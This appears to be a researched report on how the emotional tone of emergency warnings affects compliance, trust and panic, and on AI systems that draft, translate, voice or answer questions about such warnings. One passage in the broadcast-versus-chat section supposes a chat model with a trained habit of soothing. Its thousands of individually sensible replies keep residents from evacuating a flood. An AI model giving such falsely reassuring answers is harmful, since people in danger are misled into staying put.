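# Emotional tone in AI messages to the public during emergencies

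## What an emergency message has to do, and where AI now writes or speaks it

Public emergency warnings are short messages that tell people in danger what is happening and what to do. Authorities send them by phone, radio, television and siren. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft some of these messages, translate others and answer questions from people who have just received one, so software now helps determine how alarming or calm a warning sounds. In this report, *AI speaker* means any AI system that writes, translates or voices crisis information for the public, or uses it to answer their questions.

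Suppose a river is rising toward a town at two in the morning, and the county has two hours before water reaches the first houses. Nearly everyone is asleep. The alert has to wake them, they have to believe it, and they have to get up, dress the children and go. It might read:

> River County Emergency Management: The river will flood streets east of Mill Road by 4 a.m. Leave now for the high school on Hill Street. Local radio will have updates.

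The content of this message is the facts it states. Some are *threat information*: what the danger is, how bad it is and who is exposed. Others are *efficacy information*: what to do, that it works and that the listener can manage it. (The sample has little of this. It names a destination but does not mention whether the road is open.) Sutton (2025), a researcher on public warnings, sets out such facts as steps for the alert writer: where the threat is and who is at risk, when it arrives, what people should do, and where they can learn more. *Protective action* is what people do to reduce the danger, such as evacuating, sheltering or isolating.

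*Emotional tone* is the feeling a message conveys, as distinct from those facts. Adding "FLOOD! GET OUT!" to the front of the sample would leave its facts unchanged but sharply raise its *emotional intensity*, the strength of the feeling on a scale from flat to extremely urgent. Tone and content overlap somewhat, since a word like "deadly" both states how bad the flood is and frightens the reader, but either can fail without the other. In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin give a sample alert about a chemical leak in a simulated county. It uses capitals and the word "immediately", but its instruction is to "initiate SIP protocols". A reader who doesn't know that SIP means shelter in place would be frightened without knowing what to do.

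The tone of an emergency message comes from its words, the voice that speaks them and the alert signal. A voice adds pace, loudness and pitch, which acousticians measure as *fundamental frequency* (F0). The alert signal is the sound or vibration that comes before any words, and it strongly affects *perceived urgency*, meaning how pressing listeners judge a message to be. On American phones, the drafter can't control that signal. According to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the US communications regulator, all Wireless Emergency Alerts (the text-like warnings that phones display) share a common attention signal, and people learn nothing about the hazard from an alert until they pick up the phone and read it. In the river town, the signal would wake people, but what they did next would depend on the words.

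There is little room for them. The FCC caps a wireless alert at 360 characters and requires carriers to send a 90-character version for older networks, which it now proposes to retire. Warnings on radio and television can run to 1,800 characters or two minutes of audio, according to Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*. The flood message above takes 161 characters. A version for older phones might be "Flood east of Mill Rd by 4 am. Leave now for high school on Hill St.", which takes 68 and leaves too little space for the county office's full name. At that length, adding "GET OUT!" takes space from the sender's name, which people may need to believe the rest.

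### Compliance, trust and panic

*Compliance* means taking the protective action that the message asks for. Many surveys and experiments instead measure *intended compliance*, which means saying that one would take it. *Trust* is willingness to rely on the sender, both now and at the next message. *Panic* is flight or competition out of proportion to the danger and without regard for others, such as forcing other cars off the bridge to reach the high school sooner. People can be afraid without panicking, as when a frightened family complies by driving carefully to the high school.

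The same tone can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. A very intense alert might get everyone east of Mill Road to leave tonight, but if the river doesn't reach their streets, fewer people may be willing to move next time. The alert would then have been a *false alarm*, a warning of danger that doesn't exist or doesn't arrive. A soft alert avoids this problem but risks *false reassurance*, in which people in danger conclude that they are safe.

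The town of Carnation, Washington, has experienced the first of these errors many times. After a run of false alarms from the town's warning siren, a resident named Becker told the magazine Nautilus that another alarm would probably have brought a "rush of panic", followed by waiting to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," Becker said. The siren could still cause fear, as defined above, but it no longer got Becker moving. Another resident, Ribail, drove to an evacuation site each time the alarm sounded. Two people are too few to generalize from, but they responded differently to the same signal, and a measure of how alarming it sounded would not have explained the difference.

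### Drafting

*Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), a report for the climate news outlet Grist, describes a case of AI drafting in Alabama. After Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a meteorologist in the state phoned Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. A local emergency manager had used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast, and had published it even though it was inaccurate. Myers told Bittle that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in that county, and that "it did what he wanted it to do."

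The graphic may well have had the right tone but the wrong content. A frightening picture of wind suited Isaias, since Associated Press' *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026) attributed two of the deaths to falling trees. But an incorrect wind map can give people inside the marked area a false alarm and falsely reassure people just outside it. Bittle got the story from Myers, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

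Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not let employees use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts in the field believe that state and local offices already use it widely. Their belief is an informed opinion, not based on a count. If they are right, the bans create a problem, because an office that forbids AI has little reason to write rules for how AI-written messages should sound.

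AI drafting is appealing because human drafters fall into jargon and leave things out. Sutton (2025) testified that neighboring jurisdictions use "level 1, level 2, and level 3" on one side of a boundary and "Ready", "Set" and "Go" on the other to mean similar things. Software can help without composing new text. FEMA's *IPAWS Message Design Dashboard Now Available* describes a tool from the US disaster agency that produces draft alerts of 90 and 360 characters from a database covering more than 50 hazards. FEMA does not describe the tool as AI, and subject experts have vetted its hazard statements and protective guidance. A general chatbot writes new text each time, so the tone of each draft depends on the request and on whoever checks the result. Guidehouse, a consultancy, describes an approach between these two, in which researchers gave a language model a list of required contents, sample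 alerts and strict length limits. Texas Connect (2025) reports that researchers in Austin have begun to study how the public responds to AI authorship by comparing engagement with AI-written and human-written messages.

### Translation

Translation is the best-documented use. The US National Weather Service has built its own system with the company LILT, and *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025; since published in a journal, as announced by Yoksoulian, 2026) explains how it works. It began with bilingual forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The software drafted a Spanish version of each hurricane bulletin, a forecaster corrected it, and the corrections were used for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. When a new sentence exactly matched one that a person had already reviewed, the system reused that translation.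 By 2023, translating a public advisory on a tropical cyclone took five to seven minutes, down from 45 minutes to an hour.

Even that is too slow for some warnings, so their English text can go straight to the model, which reuses stored sentences where it can and generates the rest. MeriTalk reports that this takes about a minute. The most urgent messages are therefore the most likely to reach the public before any bilingual person has read them.

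The Weather Service checks its translations more for meaning than for feeling. Separate software translates the output back into English and compares it with the original, mainly using BLEU, which counts overlapping runs of words, and COMET, a neural network's estimate of similarity in meaning. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues expect the model to learn the agency's tone as well as its terminology from the human-reviewed sentences, which seems reasonable. But a Vietnamese warning slightly milder than the English could still score well on both measures.

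Machine translation can change a warning's meaning as well as its tone. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a correct Spanish message on Facebook, and Facebook's automatic translator rendered *marejada ciclónica* (storm surge) as "cyclonic dizziness" for English-speaking users. Some commenters were alarmed and others joked. The Weather Service's system had no part in the error, which occurred after the official text was public.

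Its own translations carry a notice that they "may contain omissions and errors" and that the English version is the authorized one. The notice is honest, but it doesn't help people who can't read the English version.

The system's reach is still modest. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that it offered five languages and that about a quarter of local forecast offices took part, along with the National Hurricane Center. The AI translates forecasts, watches and warnings that the Weather Service issues through channels other than phone and broadcast alerts. The Weather Service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish, but state and local authorities, who may be the ones ordering an evacuation, sent most of theirs only in English between December 2019 and December 2024. The instruction to leave the river town would therefore probably have arrived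 only in English.

Ready-made templates will fill some of this gap. The templates cover 18 kinds of emergency, and according to Slator's *Over a Dozen Attorneys General Call on FCC*, a professional translation service produced the versions in other languages. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026) gives carriers until June 12, 2028 to support them. Templates let writers and translators settle the tone in each language long before an emergency.

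### Synthetic voice

Automatic speech is still a proposal for American phone alerts. The US Geological Survey wants phones to read earthquake warnings aloud, and in June 2026 the FCC asked for public comment on the idea. The text is always "Earthquake! Expect shaking. Drop, Cover, Hold On. Protect yourself now." The Survey argues that people react faster to speech than to a wordless sound, and in an earthquake a few seconds matter. The FCC wants to know what happens when several phones speak at once in a crowded room, and whether the speech would lead people to switch alerts off. Because the words are fixed, whoever picks the synthetic voice sets the rest of the tone through its pace, loudness and pitch.

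The Weather Service is also exploring audio for its translated warnings. Software could then produce both the wording and the voice, and a listener could not tell which one made a warning sound mild.

### Chat assistants and other one-to-one exchanges

People also ask AI chatbots for advice directly. On July 29, 2025, phones around the Pacific Rim received tsunami alerts. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-made videos of giant waves that drew millions of views before fact-checkers could respond. It also mentions an AI chatbot built into a social media site. Someone who had just watched such a video could ask the chatbot a question without leaving the site, and might still be afraid when reading the answer. Later tests have measured how often assistants get such answers wrong.

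AI can also translate between two people. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a 911 center in an American city of 900,000 that uses machine translation for emergency text messages, with 55 languages listed. A dispatcher reads the translated text and replies in English, and software translates the reply into the sender's language. The sender is not told that the messages are machine-translated. The dispatcher typically does not know the sender's language, and so cannot judge whether a calming sentence still sounds calming after translation.

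### One broadcast, or many separate answers

A broadcast sends the same words to everyone it reaches, including people it was not meant for. In June 2024, Massachusetts sent a phone alert about a failure of its 911 service, and people in nearby states received it too. According to the FCC, authorities in those states had to send their own alerts explaining that the outage did not affect them. The mistake spread widely, but because everyone had received the same text, officials could read it and respond with another.

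A chat assistant leaves no such text. If ten thousand people near the rising river ask whether they really need to leave, the model writes ten thousand replies, and each person sees one. A model whose training has given it a habit of soothing may write replies that each look sensible, even kind, but together keep people across the district at home. An official who read a dozen of them might notice nothing wrong. Ten thousand human advisers would also make mistakes, but their mistakes would vary more than those of copies of one model, which are likely to lean the same way.

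Personalized alerts would fall between these cases. A July 2025 session listed in the Natural Hazards Center's *Enhancing Emergency Alert Systems and Warning Response* included an exploratory study of language models that tailor disaster alerts to the recipient. An authority would initiate each alert, but neighbors could receive different wording and reach different conclusions about how worried to be.

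In all of these arrangements, the sender learns little about how people react to the message. A firefighter at the door can see that someone has frozen or is about to go back to sleep, and can speak again more sharply. A phone alert gets no reply. A chat assistant gets only typed words, whereas the 911 staff in the study by Court and colleagues always prefer a voice call because it carries background noise and the distress in the caller's voice. The Weather Service's translation site has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each warning and a short optional survey, but people who stayed in bed because a warning seemed too mild are unlikely to use either.

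## Theories of how fear leads to action, avoidance or disbelief

Two groups of researchers have tried to explain how people respond to frightening messages. Persuasion scholars studied health campaigns, on subjects such as smoking and AIDS, and asked how much fear a message should arouse. Disaster researchers studied floods, hurricanes and chemical spills, and asked what happens between hearing a warning and leaving the house. Fear is central to the persuasion theories but hardly appears in the disaster theories, which focus on whether people believe the warning and know what to do.

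### The Extended Parallel Process Model

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model partly to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. The parallel processes are *danger control*, in which people act to reduce the danger, and *fear control*, in which they act to reduce their fear but not the danger. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes the two judgments that determine which process dominates.

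People first judge how bad a threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid and judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Those who think they can escape the threat act to reduce the danger (danger control), while those who think they can't try to reduce their fear instead (fear control). Either response is stronger when the perceived threat is greater.

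The river town's alert can illustrate all four combinations. Each version below would begin with the county's name.

| Version | Threat and efficacy | Text | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Low, low | The river may rise overnight. Residents should take appropriate precautions. | People ignore it. |
| Mild but helpful | Low, high | The river may rise overnight. The high school on Hill Street is open. The road is dry and the drive takes ten minutes. | People know where to go, but stay in bed. |
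| Alarming | High, low | The river will flood streets east of Mill Road by 4 a.m., deep enough to drown people in their homes. | People deny the danger, avoid thinking about it or turn on the county. |
| Alarming with a way out | High, high | The river will flood streets east of Mill Road by 4 a.m., deep enough to drown people in their homes. Leave now for the high school on Hill Street. The road is dry and the drive takes ten minutes. For a ride, call 555-0100. | People leave. |

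Witte uses a campaign about radon as a real example of a mild but helpful message. In 1988 US authorities urged 80 million households to test for the gas, which can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public barely responded because few people felt at risk.

A softer tone would not fix a message that is accurate and alarming but doesn't tell people how they can be protected. After the Chernobyl accident, authorities in several European countries tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear plants, in which 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Officials had tried to make the threat seem smaller when many people wanted to know about efficacy, meaning what could be done about the threat.

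The four labels describe what people perceive, which the text only partly determines. When a message gives no efficacy information, people rely on experience and prior beliefs. A family that has practiced the drive to the high school might therefore act on the alarming version. A wheelchair user who doubts that the promised ride will come might read the last version much as others read the alarming one.

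Fear control can damage trust as well as compliance. It includes avoiding the subject, minimizing the danger and *reactance*, in which people feel that the sender is manipulating them and push back. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified similar reactions in 1953, before the model existed. They found that people may respond to messages that arouse anxiety with inattention, avoidance or aggression toward the communicator.

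Witte calls the place where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy the *critical point*, and offers a formula for finding it. Suppose a resident answers four questions about the threat on a scale of 1 to 7, scoring 22 in total, and four about efficacy, scoring 7. Efficacy minus threat is −15, which predicts fear control. If news of a dry road and a ride lifts the efficacy total to 23, the difference becomes +1, which predicts action. (The numbers come from Witte's own example, about AIDS and condoms.)

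A county can use the formula to compare people within a group, but not to judge whether its alert is too frightening. A point of threat may not weigh the same as a point of efficacy, so Witte first rescales both scores around the average for the people surveyed. As a result, roughly half of any group will tend to come out as controlling their fear, however mild the message. In Witte's two pilot studies of students, the groups split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. A person who feels perfectly safe can also get a positive score, although the model predicts that this person will do nothing.

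Emotional tone and content are also linked in the model. Witte argued in 1992 that fear itself leads people to reject a message, whereas believing in the threat and in the remedy leads them to accept it. If that is right, "GET OUT!" in capitals is a risky way to raise perceived threat, because it adds fear without giving people more reason to think they can escape. Stating the depth of the water also frightens people, but it gives them a reason to leave.

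### The Warning Response Model

Witte's account starts with someone who is already paying attention to the message, which a county can't assume when it sends a warning at two in the morning. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) draws on more than 200 studies to describe the whole path from warning to response. Later researchers call this the Warning Response Model. People hear the warning, understand it, believe it, take it personally, decide what to do and then do it. They can stop at any step, and throughout they check what they have heard with other people and sources.

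This order is typical, but not everyone follows it. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who evacuates to skip school and party with friends, and an older woman who goes because her daughter insists. They offer the model as a hypothesis and note that no single study had tested all of it. Still, the model helps show where tone could matter.

Intensity helps most with hearing, since the signal has to wake people. It helps much less with understanding, by which Mileti and Sorensen mean the picture people form, whether or not it is correct. On hearing "flood", one resident may imagine a high wall of water and another runoff around the ankles. A more urgent voice might frighten both without correcting either picture, whereas giving the depth in feet would correct both.

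The next step is belief, where the tone that matters is certainty. Mileti and Sorensen want the speaker to sound convinced even when the hazard is uncertain. In their example, officials admit that they can't know whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper, but say that they have decided to recommend evacuating it. An AI speaker could easily let uncertainty about the hazard weaken its instruction. If a flood forecast were uncertain, for example, it might say "You may wish to consider leaving" instead of "Leave now."

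Belief in a warning also depends on details that writers often omit. *Ember Alerts*, which applies the model to 1,284 wildfire messages sent to American phones, found that the messages included the location and recommended action more often than the source, consequences or timing.

A frightening tone can do harm when people are deciding whether a warning applies to them. Mileti and Sorensen want people who are safe to recognize that they are safe. If only one side of Mill Road is in danger, a broadcast still reaches both sides. Naming the street can show residents which side is at risk, but everyone hears the same frightening tone. Whether people then decide to leave and manage to do so depends on having a destination and a car, and sometimes on finding a missing pet. Tone has little effect on any of these.

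Mileti and Sorensen recommend that warnings be specific, consistent, certain, clear and accurate. They do not include being frightening among these qualities, but they accept frightening facts. For example, one of their sample descriptions is of a 20-foot wall of water moving at 40 miles an hour.

### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people decide what to do when they may be in danger. The process starts with anything that might signal danger, such as the sound of water, neighbors packing a car or an official warning. People have to receive the information, pay attention to it and understand it, which they do largely without deliberation. They then form views of the threat, of the actions open to them and of the people and organizations involved, such as officials, news media and neighbors.

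Once people have formed these views, they ask themselves in turn whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they have to do it now. They move to the next question when they have a clear answer and look for more information when they don't. They may end up taking protective action, searching further or turning to what Lindell and Perry call emotion-focused coping, which resembles Witte's fear control.

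In Witte's model, self-efficacy is a belief about oneself, whereas Lindell and Perry look at what the action requires in money, time, effort, skill and help from others. "You can do this" is meant to raise confidence, while "The road is dry and the drive takes ten minutes" changes people's estimate of the effort. The second is probably the better use of space in a 360-character alert.

Lindell and Perry find that perceived threat usually matters, but that views of the protective action and of the people involved sometimes matter more. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports an example from telephone surveys, conducted between 1995 and 2012, of 400 residents at a time near petrochemical plants. Residents' views of the protective action and of what others expected predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors, but their perception of the threat did not. The surveys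 measured intended compliance among people who live with a permanent hazard, and the results might be different for a flood arriving in two hours.

In Witte's model, people may lose trust because a message frightened them, while in Lindell and Perry's model, people's existing view of the sender helps determine what they do. An extremely credible source may get people to leave at once without explaining why, but other senders have to answer people's questions.

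### Why checking with others causes delay

Mileti and Sorensen conclude that most people's first response to a warning, and perhaps their second and third, is to try to confirm it. Sociologists call this *milling*. Doermann (2019) warns in *Development of a Research-Based Short Message Creation Tool for Wildfire Emergencies* that milling can delay movement to safety and lead to injury or death.

Suppose a couple east of Mill Road reads the alert at 2:05 a.m. The street outside is dry. They turn on the radio, which is playing music, and phone a neighbor, who hasn't decided what to do either. Each unclear answer gives them a reason to ask someone else, and Lindell and Perry warn that this cycle can continue until it is too late to leave.

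The couple may think they have time to wait. People tend to look for more information and protect their property when they believe they have more time than they need to leave. Told that the water will arrive by 4 a.m. and that the drive takes ten minutes, the couple might plan to go at 3:45, and so might everyone else who made the same calculation. Lindell and Perry describe this mistake in hurricanes, when people wait too long to leave and don't allow for bad weather and heavy traffic. Because even helpful facts can encourage delay, the alert needs to say "now" as well as give the time.

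Checking also helps people understand and believe a warning, and it spreads the news. In the emergencies that Mileti and Sorensen compared, a median of 38% of the people warned had first heard informally. Checking can overlap with preparation, since one person can phone while another packs. In 2012 Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long people take to prepare mentally, so it was unclear how many minutes checking delayed them.

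People check a warning less when it is specific and repeated often. A message that is intense but short on detail could therefore lengthen the delay, because it gives people a strong reason to ask questions but few answers. Lindell and Perry report that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary, and a mild, relaxed message would make that easier.

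People can now check a warning by asking a chat assistant, among other sources. Someone who asks it whether the county's alert is serious has already heard the warning and is deciding whether to believe it. Under either disaster model, the tone of the assistant's reply could matter as much as the tone of the alert.

### Three predictions about intensity

Researchers disagree about how persuasive a message is as it becomes more frightening. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that some studies have found a straight-line relationship between fear and persuasion, while others have found a curved one.

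The simplest prediction is that more fear always helps. If so, the county should send the most alarming message the facts allow. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) gives this view some support, since strong appeals were more persuasive overall than weak ones.

*How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* describes another prediction, an inverted U in which persuasion rises with fear up to a peak and then falls as fear increases further. The defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described could explain the fall. The county would then need to find the level of fear that persuades people most and not exceed it.

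In Witte's model, the effect of a rising threat depends on efficacy. When people feel sure that they can escape, their acceptance of the message rises as the threat grows. When they feel helpless, acceptance falls from the start. When they feel moderately capable, it rises until the threat reaches a critical point, then falls. The model therefore explains the straight line and the inverted U as results from audiences with different levels of efficacy.

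Witte's model is attractive but hard to refute, because researchers who don't measure efficacy can explain almost any curve afterward by supposing that it was high, moderate or low. A fair test has to vary the intensity of the alert and the efficacy information separately. If more fear always helps, compliance should rise with intensity whether or not the alert mentions the dry road. If there is one best level of fear, compliance should peak at about the same intensity in both cases. If Witte is right, the gap in compliance between people who are told about the road and people who aren't should widen as the alert becomes more frightening.

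Li (2026), in *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, examined 228 discussion threads about a COVID-19 variant on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. As the fear language in the opening posts grew stronger, the share of negative comments rose and then fell. Fear control is one possible explanation for the fall. But the study measured the emotion in comments, not what readers did to protect themselves, and its data can't distinguish readers who were too frightened to comment from readers who had lost interest.

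A more basic doubt is whether fear directly causes action at all. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes an argument by the psychologist Baumeister and colleagues that emotion works largely as feedback. For example, a driver who is frightened while overtaking near a bend learns not to do it again. If this holds for the river town, what residents learned from the last flood would matter more than how frightened they feel tonight.

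The disaster models do not specify how people's response changes with emotional intensity. Mileti and Peek (2000) trace evacuation to two perceptions that people form just before they act: that they are in imminent danger and that leaving is the appropriate response. A more intense tone would help only if it strengthened one of these perceptions. Both models also treat panic as rare. They focus on individuals and households, whereas the social identity account of crowds concerns how strangers in danger come to act as a group.

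The table gives each theory's predictions for the outcomes that later studies measure. Some entries on trust are inferences, because only the Protective Action Decision Model explicitly includes trust in the sender as a separate factor.

| Theory | Action | Avoidance or delay | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fear always helps | Rises with intensity | Falls with intensity | No prediction |
| Fear helps up to a point | Rises with intensity, then falls | Grows once fear is strong | May fall if strong fear turns people against the sender |
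| Extended Parallel Process Model | Rises with threat while people feel able to escape | Greatest when threat is high and efficacy is low; people simply ignore low threats | Falls when frightened people feel manipulated |
| Warning Response Model | Likely when people hear, understand, believe and personalize the warning | People drop out where the message is unclear or unconvincing, and check longer if it lacks detail | Higher when warnings are accurate, consistent and certain in tone |
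| Protective Action Decision Model | Likely when the threat seems real and immediate and the action seems effective and affordable | Unclear answers lead to repeated searching, sometimes until it is too late | Existing trust makes action more likely and can shorten checking |

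## Records and interviews from disasters: do warnings cause panic?

An official who expects people to panic has a reason to understate the flood in the river town's alert, perhaps by leaving out the depth of the water or writing "as a precaution" instead of "Leave now." Disaster researchers have argued since the 1950s that the fear of panic is mostly misplaced. They have good evidence that people in danger tend to help each other. They know less about how the wording of a warning affects a crowd, because many of the people they studied learned of the danger by seeing or feeling it.

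### The idea of mass panic

In the older view, the crowd itself is the problem. As Drury, Cocking and Reicher recount in *Everyone for themselves?*, the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in 1895 that people in a crowd are less intelligent than they would be alone and more easily driven by simple emotions. Later writers added that fear spreads by contagion, and that instinct then overwhelms social ties and people compete to escape. If these writers were right, a frightening warning could itself be dangerous.

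The sociologists Quarantelli (1954) and Fritz and Williams (1957) observed that people in emergencies were more often orderly, courteous and helpful than competitive. The psychologist Jonathan Sime found in 1983 that people would rather stay with their loved ones, even at the risk of death, than escape alone.

Sime and Quarantelli also objected to the word "panic". Barr, Drury and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a collective false alarm*, summarize their objection that observers who call flight irrational are often judging it afterward, without explaining what people were thinking. So when panic is defined as flight "out of proportion to the danger", the fair comparison is with the danger as people could judge it at the time. Someone who runs from a bang that turns out to be harmless has made a mistake but has not necessarily panicked.

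By 2019, case studies and literature reviews had repeatedly concluded that panic is rare. Drury, Carter and colleagues cite many of them in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019), but acknowledge that in some evacuations people acted individually and failed to coordinate. John Drury, a social psychologist at the University of Sussex, also co-wrote the survivor interviews, the survey of officials and the studies of false alarms described below. Much of the recent evidence that panic is rare therefore comes from one group of collaborators, and their studies are not fully independent checks on each other.

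### Why strangers help each other

One explanation for good behavior in disasters is that people keep following everyday social rules, so they still queue and look after the elderly. Another is that people stay close to those they know, who calm them. Neither easily explains why people take risks for strangers, and the second implies that strangers in an unfamiliar place will panic.

The *social identity account* is an attempt to fill this gap. People can think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group, depending on the situation. When strangers see that the same danger threatens all of them, which researchers call *common fate*, they may start to see themselves as one group. They then care more about each other, find it easier to coordinate and expect help in return. In the river town, a driver with two empty seats might stop for a family from the next street because they are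 all fleeing the same flood.

The account also predicts that cooperation will be weak when people don't know what the danger is or think it threatens only some of them, because they then have less reason to feel like a group.

A survey of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile fits this account. Drury and colleagues report that people with more exposure to the disaster felt a stronger sense of common fate, and that those with a stronger sense of common fate identified more with other survivors. This identification predicted giving emotional support and, less directly, practical help. Common fate had no direct link to helping. But Drury and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their data can't show whether identifying with others came before helping them or resulted from it.

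### Interviews with 21 survivors

Drury and colleagues studied the same question by interviewing 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including two sinking ships, three football stadium disasters, a hotel fire and a bombing. They found most of the survivors through advertisements in British newspapers and through other interviewees. In interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, each person described the event, then answered questions about what people did, what they felt and whether they had a sense of unity.

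The researchers placed 12 people in a high-identification group because they had clearly felt united with the strangers around them, not just with their own friends. The other nine described no such unity or described it inconsistently. People at the same event could be in different groups. At an overcrowded beach party in Brighton, one woman who saw no danger from the tide felt that, apart from her friends, "the others were the enemy". But a survivor of the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium said, "People stopped being supporters of a football team and were just people."

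| What the interviewee reported | High identification (12 people) | Low identification (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A shared sense of danger | 11 | 6 |
| Helping other survivors | 8 | 3 |
| "Order and calm" | 5 | 2 |
| Other survivors being selfish to others | 4 | 4 |
| Panic by individuals only | 10 | 4 |
| "Mass panic" | 6 | 5 |

The last row shows that 11 of the 21 survivors said there had been mass panic, which seems to count against critics of the idea of mass panic. But all 11 also described people helping, and most described mainly orderly behavior. In the high-identification group, at least four people must have reported both mass panic and panic by individuals only. The researchers conclude that people used "mass panic" as a ready-made phrase for fear and screaming. This seems right for most of them, so officials should be wary of the word in eyewitness reports. Still, it would be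 too selective to accept what survivors said about helping and explain away everything they said about panic.

The numbers are too small for statistical tests, and Drury and colleagues don't attempt any. They acknowledge that interviews are better at showing what survivors perceived and wanted to say than what happened. Some survivors were recalling events from many years earlier. Few people like to admit pushing someone aside, and only one interviewee admitted to any selfish behavior. The researchers reply that these problems can't easily explain why the two groups differed, and that they asked about helping before unity. But the people who came forward may have been unusual, and nobody could interview those who died. The direction of cause is also unclear, since being pulled to safety by a stranger could create a feeling of unity.

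The interviews weaken the idea that frightened crowds turn on each other, but they provide little evidence about the effects of warnings, because only a few of these events involved one. In one such case, a woman on the 39th floor of a Frankfurt office tower left after an order to evacuate, when officials feared an attack by plane that never came.

### What officials believe, and what they hold back

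Belief in panic matters even if panic is rare, because officials may act on that belief. In *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, Drury, Novelli and Stott surveyed 448 people in Britain: 115 police officers, 46 civilian safety professionals such as emergency planners, 120 football stewards, 78 students and 89 other members of the public. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint.

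Police and safety professionals were close to neutral on whether crowds panic in emergencies, averaging 4.1 and 3.9. Stewards averaged 5.8, and students and the general public were also well above the midpoint. Every group agreed that crowds cooperate, but also that fear or rumor spreads through them by contagion. Police agreed both that crowds exaggerate danger and that people underestimate it. All the groups believed that the authorities are less prone to panic than the crowd.

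Every group opposed restricting information, police most of all. But people who believed more strongly in panic were more willing to restrict information, and this belief accounted for 19% of the variation in willingness. The association is moderate and doesn't show that the belief causes the willingness. Some of it may reflect differences between groups, since stewards scored high on both measures and police scored low on both. The two questions about restricting information were also only weakly related to each other, so together they were a crude measure of the attitude.

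The survey recorded opinions about hypothetical emergencies, and people may decide differently in a real one. Drury and colleagues cite earlier work on real decisions. Fear of panic led FEMA to restrict information about preparing for chemical and biological attacks. Event stewards and building managers use code words such as "Inspector Sands" to alert staff to a possible fire without telling the public. The people at risk hear a calm announcement with no information about the threat, which is about as mild as a warning can get. After a disaster, managers can also blame the crowd's "panic" for deaths that resulted from locked doors or bad planning.

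### Crushes and sudden flight

People do sometimes die in crowds. In Accra in 2001, police fired tear gas at football fans in a stadium where most of the exits were locked, and 126 people died. At Hillsborough in 1989, police opened the gates and directed fans into already overcrowded pens. When too many people press into a small space with no way out, they can suffocate even if everyone is trying to help, so panic isn't needed to explain either disaster.

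The critics have more difficulty dismissing cases where people flee a danger that isn't there. In Turin in June 2017, a crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots and ran. Three people died and more than a thousand were injured. To find out how common such events are, Barr, Drury and Choudhury searched ten years of British news reports for *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019* (2022). They found 126 false alarms, and people ran in 26 of them.

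News outlets probably overlook many false alarms in which nobody runs, so the true proportion is likely to be lower than 26 in 126. Across the 26, running injured 19 people, 16 of them on one afternoon in Oxford Street. The original fights, fires, fumes and accidents injured 47. Reports mentioned competitive behavior such as pushing or trampling at fewer than half of the 26. Elsewhere people walked away, stopped to film or went to see what was wrong.

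Most of the triggers were sudden and ambiguous, such as fights, fireworks, an overheating laptop, a smashed window and a menu board that fell over with a bang. Only one of the 26 listed triggers, a false fire alarm at London's Liverpool Street station, was a warning. This suggests official messages rarely start such flights, but we can't tell from the list how often they make one worse. For Oxford Street, for example, the list gives only "fight" as the trigger, although a loudspeaker announcement and armed police soon followed.

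### Oxford Street, November 24, 2017

*The Oxford Street False Alarm, 24th November 2017* (Bell, Drury and Barr, 2023) reconstructs that afternoon from interviews, videos, social media posts, news reports and discussions with transport and police officials. It was Black Friday, the busiest shopping day of the year, and there had already been four terrorist attacks in London that year. Just after 4:30 p.m., two men started fighting on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus underground station. Some passengers thought they heard gunshots, and someone pressed an emergency button. A recorded announcement then told everyone to leave the station.

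The announcement alone does not seem to have made everyone run. Video from one side of the station shows people walking out calmly as the announcement plays. A passenger at another exit recalled people "shuffling along like little penguins" until 10 or 12 police officers with guns came down the stairs, telling them to get out of the way. She then heard what she took to be gunshots, and people began to run, drop their shopping and fall over. Her account doesn't show whether people ran because of the police, the sounds or both, but each gave them more reason to fear an attack than the announcement did.

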